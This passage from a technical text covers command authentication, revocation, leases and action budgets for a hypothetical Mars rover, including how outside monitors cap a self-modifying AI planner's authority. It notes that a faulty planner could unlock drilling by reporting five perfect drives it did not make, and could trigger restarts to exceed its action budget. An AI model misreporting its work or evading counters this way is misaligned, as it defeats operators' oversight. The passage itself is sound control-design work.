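MAC stands for message authentication code. The rover repeats the calculation and refuses the command if its tag differs from the one received. Altering the command or the number without knowing K produces a mismatch.

The sequence number protects against replay. Suppose the rover last accepted command 118. If an attacker records that command and sends it again, it passes the tag check, but the rover rejects it because 118 has already been used. If the attacker changes the number to 119, the tag no longer matches. Radio links lose messages, so the rover has to tolerate gaps and might accept any number from 119 to 168. The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), which writes communication standards for space agencies, has a link-security standard that works broadly in this way and can also encrypt the command.

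An older CCSDS procedure numbers commands so that the ground can resend lost ones. An attacker can put the next number on a forged command, and NASA's *Space System Protection Standard* (2022) warns that the procedure is insufficient by itself.

The NASA standard requires commands to be encrypted all the way from the operations centre to where the spacecraft executes them, and advises missions to add authentication wherever possible. Missions more than 2 million kilometres from Earth may relax the protection of the radio link if protecting it would be a significant burden and the threat is low. Mars is always more than 50 million kilometres away, so the rover meets the distance condition, but a spacecraft near the Moon does not. If the main link uses encryption, any backup link needs at least authentication, since an attacker would otherwise use the backup.

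Some backup commands go straight to the hardware and take effect on receipt, without passing through flight software. They can rescue a spacecraft whose computer has crashed. But a software gate cannot check them, so they can bypass the operating envelope, and the radio hardware has to authenticate them.

Link security protects only one hop. If the rover's commands pass through an orbiter, the orbiter removes the protection used on the link from Earth and applies new protection for the link to the surface. An intruder in the orbiter could alter a command between those two steps. Bundle Protocol Security, defined in the Internet standard RFC 9172, can protect the command from end to end. A bundle is a message that relays can store until their next link opens. The sender attaches an integrity check to the part that must not change, such as the drive command, and can also encrypt it. Relays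 can still update the delivery information around that part, and can still delay or discard the bundle.

RFC 9172 leaves replay protection to the chosen cryptographic method or to the application, so the rover still needs sequence numbers. Bundles that take different routes may also arrive out of order. If 121 arrives before 120, a rover that remembers only the highest number will refuse a genuine command, so it should keep a list of the recent numbers it has used. (A genuine command that arrives days late is a separate problem, for when contact resumes.)

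Thummala and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a spacecraft has five minutes to manoeuvre for an image and the command fails its cryptographic check. The software can reject the command, accept it within narrower limits, or switch to a more conservative mode and lose the image. Accepting it is hard to justify unless the spacecraft could have made the same manoeuvre without a command, because otherwise an attacker could get a forged command accepted just by waiting for an urgent moment.

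### Genuine commands from the wrong people

An intruder can send commands that pass authentication. In February 2022, attackers got into the trusted ground network that managed Viasat's KA-SAT satellite-internet service. Thummala and colleagues describe how the attackers then used legitimate management commands to wipe tens of thousands of the service's terminals. The satellite was unharmed.

A limit on the commands themselves might have helped, whereas stronger cryptography on the link to the terminals would not have, because the attackers were already at the trusted end. Suppose the system allows only 100 terminals to be erased an hour until somebody confirms that the first ones have restarted. Erasing 30,000 would then take 300 hours, or twelve and a half days, and customers would complain on the first day. The limit must sit outside the network that sends the commands, or the same intruder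 can remove it.

### Three spacecraft lost after their operators' own commands

Operators can do the same kind of damage by mistake. *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (Prokop, 2023) covers 47 incidents, most of them in aerospace, in which software behaved unexpectedly. The error was in the program's logic in 62% of cases, in configurable data in 13% and in input from sensors or operators in 25%. The incidents are well-known failures rather than a random sample, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

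Viking Lander 1 had worked on Mars since 1976, and by January 1982 three of its four batteries were losing capacity. Engineers wrote a new charging sequence, and an antenna station on Earth sent it on 19 November 1982. The lander never transmitted again. According to Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission to Mars*, the new sequence had overwritten the part of memory that told the main antenna where to point. One of the lander's two receivers had already failed, and the other was permanently connected to that antenna, so the error cut communication in both directions. (NASA dates the faulty command to 11 November, which conflicts with Mudgway's more detailed chronology.)

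Staff loaded each command into the station's computer by hand, and a second group read it back and checked its bit pattern. This procedure could show that the station was about to send exactly what the engineers had written, but not that the engineers had chosen the right addresses. Since January, the lander had also carried a program that would switch on the transmitter if about two months passed without a command. The program protected against a failed receiver, but it relied on the same pointing data.

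The recovery effort lasted four months. Engineers ran an old simulation to work out where the antenna would point if battery settings were used as its pointing angles, and the stations eventually sent 30 commands every 20 minutes. They received no reply, so it remains a well-supported inference that the memory was overwritten.

On 29 August 1988, controllers sent new instructions to the Soviet probe Phobos 1, which was on its way to Mars. According to The Space Review, a single wrong character and a lack of safeguards in the flight operating system caused the system that controlled the probe's orientation to switch off. NASA's *Phobos 1* dates the shutdown to 2 September. Roald Sagdeev, who headed the responsible institute, said that someone had left a character out (Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988)). The chapter headings of *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight* attribute the loss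 to "dead code", leftover code that the mission no longer needed and that engineers had not locked away securely enough. The probe turned away from the Sun, and its antenna turned away from Earth. American experts hoped that its computers would correct the problem within three or four weeks (Los Angeles Times' *Solar Study Plan Hindered as Soviet Spacecraft Phobos 1 Loses Contact*), but controllers never recovered it.

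Mars Global Surveyor failed much more slowly. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), a review board's preliminary report, traces the loss to September 2005, when operators updated an antenna setting on the orbiter's two redundant control systems but entered it with slightly different precision on each. The difference was numerically harmless, but after a memory readout revealed it, the team sent a correction to the wrong addresses in June 2006. This error removed the limits on how far a solar panel could turn and corrupted the direction in which the antenna would point in an emergency.

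Nothing happened for five months, until a routine command on 2 November 2006 drove the panel against its mechanical stop. The orbiter's fault protection classified the panel as stuck and turned the spacecraft to an emergency orientation, which exposed one battery to the Sun. The battery overheated, and the power software wrongly treated this as overcharging and stopped charging it. The other battery could not carry the load alone, and both were probably empty within 12 hours. The ground team saw alarms during a 13-minute contact, but no sign of immediate danger. At the next contact, two hours later, the main receivers detected nothing because the spacecraft's antenna was pointing away from Earth.

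The board found that the team had followed its procedures and that the procedures were inadequate. It also noted that budgets and staff had shrunk over the mission's four extensions, though it found no direct evidence that this had caused the loss.

### Which controls would have worked

These three commands came from people authorized to send them, so authentication would have passed each one. The table gives a hindsight judgement on three other controls. Staged activation means trying a change on a small scale or for a limited time before making it permanent.

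| Case | Approval by a second person | Validation on board | Staged activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viking Lander 1 | Only if that person checked the addresses against a current memory map | Yes, by refusing battery data in the antenna's part of memory | Yes, by restoring the old data if Earth stayed silent |
| Phobos 1 | Unreliable, because one character is easy to miss | Yes, by refusing to switch off orientation control in flight | Possibly, if the probe kept enough power to undo the change |
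| Mars Global Surveyor | Only with the same check of addresses | Yes, by refusing to let an antenna update change the panel limits | Not with a short trial, because the fault stayed hidden for months |
| Viasat terminals | Yes, if the approval came from outside the breached network | Partly, by refusing to erase a terminal's only copy of its software | Yes, by erasing a few terminals first |

Onboard validation does best, and *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight* also lists insufficient verification by the onboard computer as the problem on Mars Global Surveyor. But in an emergency, engineers may need to write to the addresses that the validator protects, as they tried to do with Viking. The rover therefore needs an override, and it makes sense to protect it with the two independent approvals that SPARTA requires for commands with unrecoverable consequences.

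A simpler check would also have helped Mars Global Surveyor. The team had found the original mismatch by reading out the memory. If the team had read the memory again after the June correction and compared it with the intended contents, they would have found two changed settings and had almost five months to repair them.

On all three spacecraft, the mistake also disabled the means of correcting it. Changes that could affect the antenna, orientation or power supply should be controlled more strictly than other changes of the same size, and the spacecraft should be able to reverse them without help.

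### Sending new software

Updates to a remote system are slow as well as risky. Thummala and colleagues take a small satellite that receives 9.6 kilobits per second for 600 seconds a day. At eight bits to the byte, the most it can receive is

9,600 × 600 / 8 = 720,000 bytes, or about 0.72 megabytes a day

A complete software image is often tens of megabytes. At this rate, a 20-megabyte image takes 28 days to upload, and a modest AI model with 100 million weights of one byte each takes 139 days. Both figures assume the satellite receives nothing else. Engineers can send only the differences between the old software and the new, but then they must know exactly what is already on board.

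A failed update can leave a spacecraft unable to start, and nobody can go and reset it. One protection is to keep two copies of the software in separate banks of memory. For the rover, an update would go like this:

1. The rover keeps running the old software from bank A while the new software arrives in pieces in bank B.
2. It checks that the pieces are complete and that their cryptographic signature is valid.
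3. It restarts from bank B and starts a rollback timer, set to three days for example.
4. If the software fails its self-test, or the timer runs out before Earth sends a confirmation, the rover restarts from bank A.
5. If the confirmation arrives in time, bank B becomes the normal choice.

The timer has to be longer than the expected contact gap. With a three-day timer, a team that activates an update just before an 18-day solar conjunction will lose it even if it works. An attacker can also make the team lose an update by jamming the confirmation, which may bring back a security flaw that the update was meant to fix. A very long timer, however, leaves a rover running bad software for longer.

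SPARTA also suggests that when a new module fails its self-test during a contact gap, the software should confirm the fault and then automatically return to a trusted "golden" image. The operations team usually still makes the final decisions. The golden image needs the strictest protection because the rover falls back on it when everything else has failed. These measures use scarce memory and add complexity, and Thummala and colleagues note that low-cost missions often omit some of them.

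Prokop found restarting ineffective when software keeps running but gives wrong results, as it did in 87% of the incidents. If a wrong setting is stored outside the software image, the old software will read it too after a rollback. However, some data has to survive a rollback, because if the rover also restored its old replay counter, it would accept recorded commands again.

### Keys that have to last the whole mission

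The rover can check an update's signature only because it already trusts some key. A trust anchor is a key or component that a system accepts without further proof and uses to check everything else. On a spacecraft, the hardware behind the trust anchor is fixed at launch. Thummala and colleagues list the encryption circuits, start-up checks and key storage layout among the parts that nobody can replace afterwards. A software update can change keys or algorithms only if the designers planned for it and the hardware supports the change.

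A spacecraft launched in 2025 might carry hardware for RSA-4096, a form of public-key cryptography that looks like a cautious choice today. On a fifteen-year mission, it would still depend on that hardware in 2040, when a quantum computer might be able to break RSA-4096. The designers have to predict attacks over the whole life of the mission because they can't replace the hardware after launch, as a company on Earth could. Repair missions in orbit may eventually make replacement possible for some satellites.

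The choice of key also determines who can issue commands. With a shared secret key, any computer that can check a command can also create one. Some small satellites share one such key with a single ground station and never change it, so anyone who copies the key from the station can command the satellite for as long as it operates. With public-key signatures, the rover holds only a checking key, which can't be used to forge commands, but checking them takes more computation.

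Changing a key, like changing the antenna's direction, is risky because a mistake can lock out the people who would correct it. If operators send a new secret key encrypted under the old one, a thief who has the old key can read the new one too. Operators can avoid this by loading spare keys before launch and later sending only an instruction to switch. The rover should keep accepting the old key until a command under the new key has succeeded, unless the operators are replacing the old key because someone stole it, since the thief could use it during the wait.

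### When radiation changes a setting

Nobody has to send a command for a security setting to change. In space, a charged particle can flip a single bit in memory from 0 to 1 or back. Thummala and colleagues describe what this can do to command checks:

- **The key itself:** the rover rejects every genuine command, which looks like an attack or a broken radio.
- **The number that selects a key:** the rover uses the wrong key, and if that is a leftover test key, it may accept an attacker's commands.
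- **The setting that requires authentication:** if it flips from 1 to 0, the rover may stop checking commands altogether.
- **The replay counter:** old commands look new, or new ones look old.

A single flipped bit can have a large effect on the replay counter. Suppose the counter is at 118, which is 1110110 in binary. If the first bit flips, the counter falls to 54, and the rover will accept recorded commands 55 to 118 again. If instead the 0 to the left of that bit flips to 1, the counter jumps to 246, and the rover refuses genuine command 119.

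Engineers already have defences from ordinary reliability work. Error-correcting codes store extra bits that let the computer repair a flipped bit, and regular "scrubbing" rewrites the memory before errors accumulate. For a setting as important as authentication, designers can use a long pattern instead of one bit and treat everything except the exact "off" pattern as "on", so that a single flip can never disable the check. Better still, they can leave the "off" setting out of the flight version and delete test keys before launch.

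Power shortages can have a similar effect. When the battery runs low, a spacecraft switches off its less important functions. If the designers included logging or security monitoring among them, those functions stop when the spacecraft is under the most stress. In effect, the power software has authority over the log settings, even if the permissions table doesn't grant it.

### Systems that modify themselves

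An AI planner may change itself, as well as being changed by people or accidents. For example, it may store lessons from earlier drives, add a routine or rewrite part of its own code. The operators then have to decide whether the permissions they granted before the change still apply.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose a fixed ceiling. When operators issue a grant, they set the largest authority B that it can ever confer, a smaller authority that is active at the start, and a list of changes that the grant can survive. If the system later proposes that authority P should be active, an outside monitor allows only the part that lies within the ceiling:

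active authority = P ∩ B

For the rover, B might cover photographs, driving in the corridor and drilling one core, with only photographs and driving active at first. Drilling might become active after five drives without a wheel slip. If the planner then includes a second core in a request, the monitor removes it, however good the planner's record is, because only a new grant from people can raise B.

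The good record is also limited evidence, because if the planner writes its own drive reports, a faulty planner can unlock the drill by reporting five perfect drives. Zhang and Zhang accept this and guarantee only the ceiling. A tighter guarantee requires evidence that the planner can't produce, such as an independent evaluation or a fresh approval from Earth.

The list of permitted changes is separate from the ceiling. The rover's grant might stay valid after the rover loads a new terrain map, but not after it loads new model weights. If the weights change, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is only taking a photograph. If every byte of the software had to stay the same, the rover would be safer in theory but would lose its authority whenever it stored a new observation. Changes to logging, approval rules or the monitor need a path that the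 planner cannot use.

Zhang and Zhang prove that a self-modifying system cannot exceed the ceiling if the monitor checks every protected action, accounts for all the effects of each one and lies outside the system's control, and if any helper program receives only part of its parent's authority. Accounting for all the effects is the hardest condition to meet. The guarantee fails if, for example, the monitor does not account for the fact that "collect sample" also seals a tube. The proposal includes no measurements. Choosing the ceiling also remains difficult, because a high ceiling protects little but lowering it means more waiting for Earth.

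Copies can exceed a limit together, just as delegated permissions can. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, consider a program that may spend 100 units and produces two modified versions of itself, which could spend 200 if each inherited its limit. Zhu and Wang instead divide what the parent has left:

child 1's budget + child 2's budget ≤ parent's budget − what the parent has spent

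If the parent has used 60 of its 100 units, the two children share the remaining 40. The parent loses its authority in the same indivisible step that activates the children, so a crash halfway through cannot leave all three running. A rollback brings back the old version as a new program with a new number and 40 units, not the original 100. Reinstalling last week's planner therefore does not give the rover back a sample tube that it has already used. Neither a modified version nor another program under the same control can approve the modified version.

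Zhu and Wang tested their rules on 32 prepared decisions, each run in two ways, and all 64 results were as expected. The rules also held in 16 simulated crashes and 32 tests of competing requests. These tests show that the program follows its rules, but the program does not check digital signatures, as a real system would need to.

The method depends on a ledger, a permanent record of every version and how much of the budget it has used. Every protected action must go through the ledger, and planners must not be able to alter it. If the current record is unavailable, the system refuses the action or holds it. A ledger on Earth would block the rover's protected actions during every contact gap, so the ledger has to be on board, where radiation can corrupt it, just as radiation can corrupt a replay counter. Two rovers that cannot reach each other can't share one ledger. Their operators would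 have to divide the budget before the gap, and a rover that ran out could not use what the other had left.

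## Authority that expires, and why revocation fails without a link

The hypothetical rover's mandate permits driving for seven days. Suppose a solar conjunction begins just after the rover receives the mandate. A day later, the driving team finds that its map omits a patch of soft sand inside the corridor and wants to withdraw the permission to drive. On an office network, an administrator would delete the permission from a server, and the next check would fail. But the rover's gate uses permissions stored on board, and the team can't send it a command for more than two weeks.

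Revocation means withdrawing a grant before it would have ended. The argument that it fails without a link has three premises:

1. When people elsewhere revoke a grant, the revocation affects the machine only once a message about it arrives.
2. During a contact gap, the machine receives the same inputs whether or not anybody has sent that message.
3. The machine either performs the action or doesn't, and it can base that choice only on its inputs and what it has stored.

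Any rule the rover follows during silence therefore gives the same answer whether or not Earth has revoked its permission to drive. A rover that keeps driving will sometimes drive after its permission has been revoked, and one that stops will sometimes stop when it still has permission. Choosing at random doesn't help. If the rover drives with probability p, it errs with probability p when Earth has revoked the permission and 1 − p when it hasn't, so the two error probabilities always add up to 1.

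A revocation cannot stop a machine from acting before it arrives. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) proves a version of this for copied data. Two computers hold copies of one value. The first changes its copy, the network loses every message between them, and somebody asks the second for the value. If the second computer has to answer, it can only give the old value. The answer is the same if the messages are delayed until after it is given. Similarly, a revocation that arrives after the machine has acted does no more to prevent that action than one that never arrives.

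Granting permission is easier than withdrawing it. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) explains the general difference with an election in which three people choose between two candidates. Once one candidate has two votes, anyone can announce the winner, because the last ballot can't change the result. If each candidate has one vote, nobody can safely announce a final "no winner" until an official closes the polls. Hellerstein calls such an irrevocable decision a commitment.

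A system is monotone if new information only adds to its earlier answers. Hellerstein proves that separated parties can keep every permitted answer both available and consistent exactly when the system meets a generalized form of this condition. Permissions that only accumulate meet it, since a rover that may drill today will still have that permission after any later message. Revocation violates it because a later message can change "allowed" to "refused".

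### Ways around the argument

Designers could define revocation as taking effect only on receipt, so that the rover never acts on withdrawn authority, but this would not prevent harm done before the message arrives, such as the rover getting stuck in sand. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), a proposal for checking the actions of AI agents, makes its guarantees only until the machine that checks a permission observes the revocation. But it also calls the time between the theft of a key and its revocation an "irrecoverable exposure interval", because nobody can undo the actions completed in it.

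Designers could also delay the rule change itself. *ACGreGate* (2018) describes access-control servers that keep their copies of the rules strictly consistent, so a change has to wait if the network splits. Everyone then follows the same rules, but the driving team can't withdraw the permission, even in its own copy, until conjunction ends.

A permission can end without a message if the original grant specified when it would end, or if the system can itself detect the reason for withdrawing it, such as a broken wheel. Neither helps with the sand, because only people on Earth know about it and they discovered it after the communications gap began.

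A backup radio that carries only a "stop" signal would help whenever the signal gets through. If no signal arrives, however, the rover can't tell whether its permission is intact or the signal was jammed. The rover could also limit itself to actions that would be allowed whether or not its permission had been revoked, such as taking photographs. That is often sensible, but it doesn't settle whether the rover may drive. The next section discusses what a machine may do when it receives no signal.

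Authority can still be revoked during an outage if somebody nearby can make the decision. A ship's master can withdraw an autopilot's authority in seconds, and a crew orbiting Mars could do the same for a rover on the surface. But during an outage, the company ashore can't dismiss a master it no longer trusts, or pass on a warning that only it has received. Local authority therefore works for dangers that a trusted person nearby can see.

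Machines can share this role. In *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026), which deals with AI agents on computing clusters, a quorum of coordinating computers must certify each decision. Every working computer regularly sends the coordinators a signed status report. They grant it a further period of authority if the report is clean and expel it if the report is bad. If the coordinators lose their quorum, their count of certified decisions stops, so they don't expel healthy computers merely because time has passed. But they also can't grant new periods, so each computer's authority ends when its own timer shows that its current period is over.

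Five rovers could use a similar scheme with a majority of three. If a ridge cuts off two of them, the other three can still grant and revoke permissions among themselves, but the isolated pair can't. A majority can also be wrong, since five rovers with the same faulty map would all approve a drive into the sand.

### Leases

A lease is a grant that ends at a set time unless somebody renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the method for computers that keep copies of files from a central server. A workstation with a ten-second lease on a file can use its copy for that long without checking with the server again. If somebody else wants to change the file, the server first requests the workstation's approval. If the workstation is unreachable, the server waits until the lease expires before allowing the change.

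The lease is a commitment in Hellerstein's sense. The server rules out a change for ten seconds, much as an official rules out further votes by closing the polls, so the workstation can safely act without asking. The rover's operators do much the same when they grant seven days of driving. They accept that they may be unable to withdraw the permission sooner, and in return it expires even if they send nothing.

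Once a lease has expired, the people at home can also conclude, without hearing from the rover, that it is no longer driving under that grant, and they can send a second vehicle across the same ground. How reliable that conclusion is depends on how accurately the rover's clock keeps time and how reliably its gate enforces the expiry.

Gray and Cheriton contrast their method with a version of the Andrew file system, which in effect gave workstations leases that never expired and notified them when files changed. If a notice didn't get through, the server changed the file anyway, and the workstation could keep using the old copy for up to ten minutes, until its next routine check. A rover permission that never expires and relies on a revocation command would have the same weakness, with no routine check to limit how long the rover could keep using it.

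Revocation often achieves little even where links are good. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) measured how long website certificates stay valid after the domain's registration lapses. Issuers can revoke these certificates, but they do it so rarely that revocation barely changed the measured lifetimes. In the few cases where they did, the median dangerous period shrank by 82 days, or 92%. Revocation therefore works well when people use it over a working link, but an expiry date takes effect without anyone having to act.

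### How long a lease should be

Distance uses up part of a lease. In slightly simplified form, Gray and Cheriton's formula is

usable time = max(0, lease length − delivery time − allowance for clock error)

When Mars is at its farthest, a 24-hour lease loses 22 minutes to delivery. If the allowance is another 5 minutes, 23 hours and 33 minutes remain. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests permissions that last about five minutes for software agents on networks. At that distance, such permissions would expire well before they reached Mars.

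Short leases add little overhead on a local network, where a renewal takes milliseconds. Gray and Cheriton calculated that a ten-second lease would cut the traffic for checking copies to a tenth of what it would be if workstations checked every time, and that the server's total load would be within 5% of its load under leases that never expire. They recommended short leases because longer ones would bring little further benefit.

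That reasoning fails when renewals are rare. A lease has to outlast the longest wait for a renewal, or the rover will stop while its operators still want it to work. If the rover has one contact a day and might miss two in a row, the lease has to last more than three days. The seven-day mandate would expire 11 days before the end of an 18-day conjunction.

An opponent can also exploit a short lease by jamming the renewals, which stops the machine without requiring a stolen key. A military drone with a ten-minute lease on its authority to keep flying a search pattern loses that authority after ten minutes of jamming. A ten-hour lease would let it continue, but it could then also keep flying for nine hours while its operators tried to recall it.

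### Action budgets

An action budget ends an agent's authority after a set number of actions, however long they take. The OpenID Foundation, which writes standards for logging in across websites, recommends such limits in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) and considers time limits alone a poor fit for agents that act very quickly. It also calls revocation "largely unsolved" for permissions that agents pass along a chain without contacting the issuer.

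Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares the two kinds of limit. If an agent performs v operations per unit of time and its lease lasts for time L, then the number of unauthorized operations after a revocation is at most

v × L under a lease, and n under a budget of n operations

If an agent with a budget of n operations has already used k, it can perform only n − k more before it has to ask for a new budget, and the authority refuses. A faster agent reaches the refusal sooner but can't perform more operations.

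Parakhin also simulated an agent that performs 100 operations in each time step and loses its authority at the start:

| Method | Setting | Unauthorized operations |
|---|---|---|
| Lease | 60 steps | 6,000 |
| Regular check with the authority | Every 23 steps | 2,400 |
| Immediate notice of revocation | Arrives after 5 steps | 500 |
| Action budget | 50 operations | 50 |

The budget allowed 120 times fewer unauthorized operations than the lease because the comparison was between a 60-step lease and a budget that lasts half a step. The agent worked at a constant rate, so all ten runs gave identical results and each figure is the product of the settings. The simulation confirms that the program follows the formulas. The figure for regular checks assumes a delay of one step rather than five. With five, Parakhin's formula gives 2,800.

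Operation budgets did no better than time-based leases when agents worked slowly. In a simulated bank where ten agents each acted in about half the time steps, a 120-step lease allowed 29.9 unauthorized operations on average, and a budget of 60 operations allowed 32.3.

Renewing a budget also takes time. If a renewal takes as long as one operation, renewals add 2% to the total time with a budget of 50 operations and 10% with a budget of 10. Parakhin assumes here that the authority is close by and answers quickly.

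### The same comparison during a contact gap

Suppose the rover performs 10 actions an hour on a 24-hour lease, and operators on Earth revoke the lease just after it begins. The rover can still perform 10 × 24 = 240 actions. A budget of 20 actions would limit it to 20, but the rover would use up that budget in two hours even when nobody has revoked anything. If the next contact is 24 hours away, it would then sit idle for 22 hours.

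To keep working through a gap of G hours, the rover needs

L ≥ G and n ≥ v × G

The shortest sufficient lease and the smallest sufficient budget each permit v × G actions after a revocation, or 240 in this example. The budget's large advantage in the simulation came from frequent renewals, which the gap prevents. Parakhin correctly notes that an agent cut off from its authority stays within its remaining budget, but the agent's work may also stop when that budget runs out.

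An action budget keeps one advantage over a time-limited lease when the system is offline. The number of actions a lease permits depends on how fast the planner acts, and a faulty or hijacked planner may not keep to the expected rate. At 1,000 actions an hour, a 24-hour lease permits 24,000 actions, while a budget of 240 still permits 240. The difference matters little for drilling, since a drill can't go that fast, but a great deal for commands that delete files or send radio messages. Operators can set both limits so that authority expires when either is reached.

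Parakhin also warns that a budget limits the number of operations but not their effects, so a hostile agent could use it on the most damaging ones. Separate budgets for each type of action address this. The table divides the rover's 240 actions by type, using illustrative numbers, and shows the worst outcome if somebody revokes the grant at the start. It ignores the mandate's other limits.

| Type of action | Own budget | Worst case with separate budgets | Worst case with one budget of 240 |
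|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 200 | 200 photographs | 240 photographs |
| Laser measurement | 24 | 24 measurements | 240 measurements |
| Ten-metre drive | 15 | 150 metres | 2.4 kilometres |
| Drill and seal a core | 1 | One tube used | Every tube used |

The rover can perform the same 240 actions either way and work through the whole gap. Separate budgets sharply reduce the two outcomes that could harm the mission most, while still allowing plenty of photographs. They are less flexible, because a rover that has used its 15 drives can't exchange spare photographs for a sixteenth.

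The gate has to count each command against every budget it affects. Even 200 permitted photographs can do harm if they fill the storage the audit log needs.

Even the separate budgets may not keep the rover out of the sand patch. If the sand lies within the first 150 metres, the rover will reach it on the first day. Budgets limit how much a machine does after a revocation, but the first permitted action may be the harmful one. Operators have to decide before the communications gap whether the benefit of such an action is worth the risk, because they won't be able to withdraw permission during it.

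### Clocks and counters

A lease depends on the holder's clock. According to Gray and Cheriton, clock errors are dangerous when the holder's clock runs slow or the grantor's runs fast, because the holder then continues after the lease has expired on the grantor's clock. The opposite errors only waste time. The two clocks don't need to show the same time of day, as long as the lease is stated as a duration and the clocks' drift has a known limit.

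Ordinary clock drift is easy to allow for, since a clock that is off by 20 parts per million gains or loses only about 31 seconds over 18 days. A reset is much worse. If a restart sets the rover's clock back from Sunday to the previous Monday, a lease that has just expired looks valid for six more days. Ships often take their time from satellite navigation, so someone who sends a ship false navigation signals may be able to extend its permissions.

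A monotonic clock avoids this problem because it only runs forward and nobody can set it. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* uses one in each computer and counts from the moment the computer sent its status report:

expiry = time of sending + lease length − safety margin

Suppose the rover sends its report at 10:00, when Mars is farthest from Earth. Earth grants a 24-hour lease at 10:22, and the grant arrives at 10:44. The rover counts the 24 hours from when it sent its report and subtracts a 5-minute margin, so it stops at 9:55 the next day, 27 minutes before Earth counts the lease as over. The rover loses 49 minutes of working time, but the error always makes it stop early rather than late.

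Many monotonic clocks reset to zero when the computer restarts, so the rover needs either a small clock with its own battery or a saved record of how much of the lease has elapsed. A saved record doesn't cover the time the power was off. If nothing on board can establish how long that was, the safe choice is to treat the lease as expired, although a harmless restart could then stop the rover until the next contact.

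A budget works without a clock, which is another reason to combine it with a lease. It requires a monotonic counter, a number that can only increase and that survives a loss of power. The gate should raise the counter before it allows the action. If the power fails between the two steps, the rover loses one action. If the gate allowed the action first, a power failure before the counter was raised would leave that action uncounted, and a planner that could trigger restarts could do this repeatedly to exceed its budget.

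Daily budgets make the limit depend on the clock again. A seven-day lease with a limit of 150 metres a day permits 1,050 metres in total, but a clock that jumps ahead by a day releases the next 150 metres early. A cap on the whole lease, alongside the daily limit, prevents this error from increasing the total distance.

### Permissions that holders can narrow

Operators have to put these limits into a form that the rover can check without asking anybody. A token is a small file that states what its holder may do and carries cryptographic proof of who issued it. Macaroons, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Macaroons*, are tokens that any holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. They use a chain of the authentication codes that also protect commands:

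t₀ = MAC(K, identifier)

t₁ = MAC(t₀, "expires Sunday noon")

t₂ = MAC(t₁, "photographs only")

The token contains the identifier, both restrictions and only the last code, t₂. Anyone holding the token can add a restriction by using t₂ as the key for the next code. To remove "photographs only", they would need t₁, which they can't work out from t₂. The gate has the secret key K, so it recalculates the chain and compares the result with the code in the token.

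The rover's planner could hold the token that ends with t₁, add "photographs only" and pass the result to a camera program. The planner can do this without contacting Earth, and the camera program can't recover the planner's token from its own. A macaroon can also require fresh proof from another party. On a ship, a token might authorize a course change only with the master's approval, which the ship can obtain without a link to shore.

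Macaroons rely on a shared secret key, so a gate that can check one can also create one. Biscuit, a later token format that is now an Eclipse Foundation project, avoids this by using public-key signatures. Holders can add blocks that restrict the token further, and changing or removing a block makes the signature check fail. In an example from Biscuit's documentation, a token is 249 bytes, or 385 after a holder restricts it. A 9.6-kilobit-per-second link would send the larger one in about a third of a second.

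Cryptography protects the list of restrictions, but the program that reads the list can still apply it incorrectly. ArdurAI's *ADR-017* (2026), a design record from a small software project, describes a checker that let a list of permitted tools in a later block replace the earlier list. If the first block permitted only photographs and the holder added a block that permitted photographs and drilling, such a checker would allow drilling, and every signature would still be valid. A correct checker allows only what appears in all the lists.

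Neither format solves revocation. Birgisson and colleagues list four approaches to it:

- credentials that last only a short time
- a requirement for fresh proof
- an outside record, such as a list of revoked credentials
- credentials in several parts, which the holder has to gather anew

Short-lived credentials need contact for every replacement, and the other revocation methods need contact with another party at the time of use. Biscuit relies on records outside the token for revocation, according to its documentation. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* calls revocation "extremely hard or even impossible" for tokens that a machine checks entirely offline.

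Tokens can't keep a count either, because holders can copy them. If the gate checked only the token, a holder could drill two cores with two copies of a one-core token. The gate has to store the number of cores already drilled under each original grant.

### Passing authority on

When one program passes authority to another, the recipient should never get more than the giver has. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, make this a general rule for AI agents and attach an expiry date and a record of origin to each grant. For a parent grant and the child grant made from it, the rules are

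authority(child) ⊆ authority(parent)

expiry(child) ≤ expiry(parent)

A parent with an action budget also has to divide its remaining actions among its children, as Zhu and Wang require for modified copies of a program.

When a parent loses its authority, the gate has to work out which children lose theirs. A list of current permissions isn't enough, because it doesn't show where each permission came from. Suppose the planner and the sampling program are both permitted to drill, and Earth revokes the planner's grant. The sampling program has to stop if its permission came only from the planner, but it may continue if it also has a separate grant from Earth.

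Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, prove that the number of such hidden differences can grow exponentially with the number of programs. The memory needed to tell them apart is nevertheless small. In their construction, N programs that pass on one permission can differ in

N(N − 1)/2 bits

of relevant history even when every program can currently do the same things. For ten programs that is 45 bits, less than six bytes. A rover can easily store it, provided that its designers record who granted what.

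The AI planner shouldn't do this bookkeeping. Choi and colleagues gave four language models extracts of a permission history, capped at 256 tokens (roughly 200 words), and tested them on pairs of cases with the same current permissions but opposite correct answers. The models got both cases right in at most 2 of 16 pairs. When a trusted program also supplied the correct decision, they got 15 or 16 pairs right. The low scores partly reflect missing information, because the two cases in a pair could look the same in the extracts. For a rover, it is simpler to let the gate decide from complete records.

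Revoking the first grant also doesn't show that all the work based on it has stopped. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that a token may already have been used to obtain another token or to start a job that never checks the original again, and the operators can only find out whether this has happened once contact returns.

### When the evidence for a permission lapses

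The machine itself can detect some reasons for withdrawing a permission, so the gate can respond without a message from the operators. The operators might have permitted drives of 150 metres a day because the rover passed its driving tests with six working wheels. If a wheel motor fails, the test results are still genuine but no longer apply to the rover.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, builds a general method on this distinction. Evidence e supports a permission at time t only if

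Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ)

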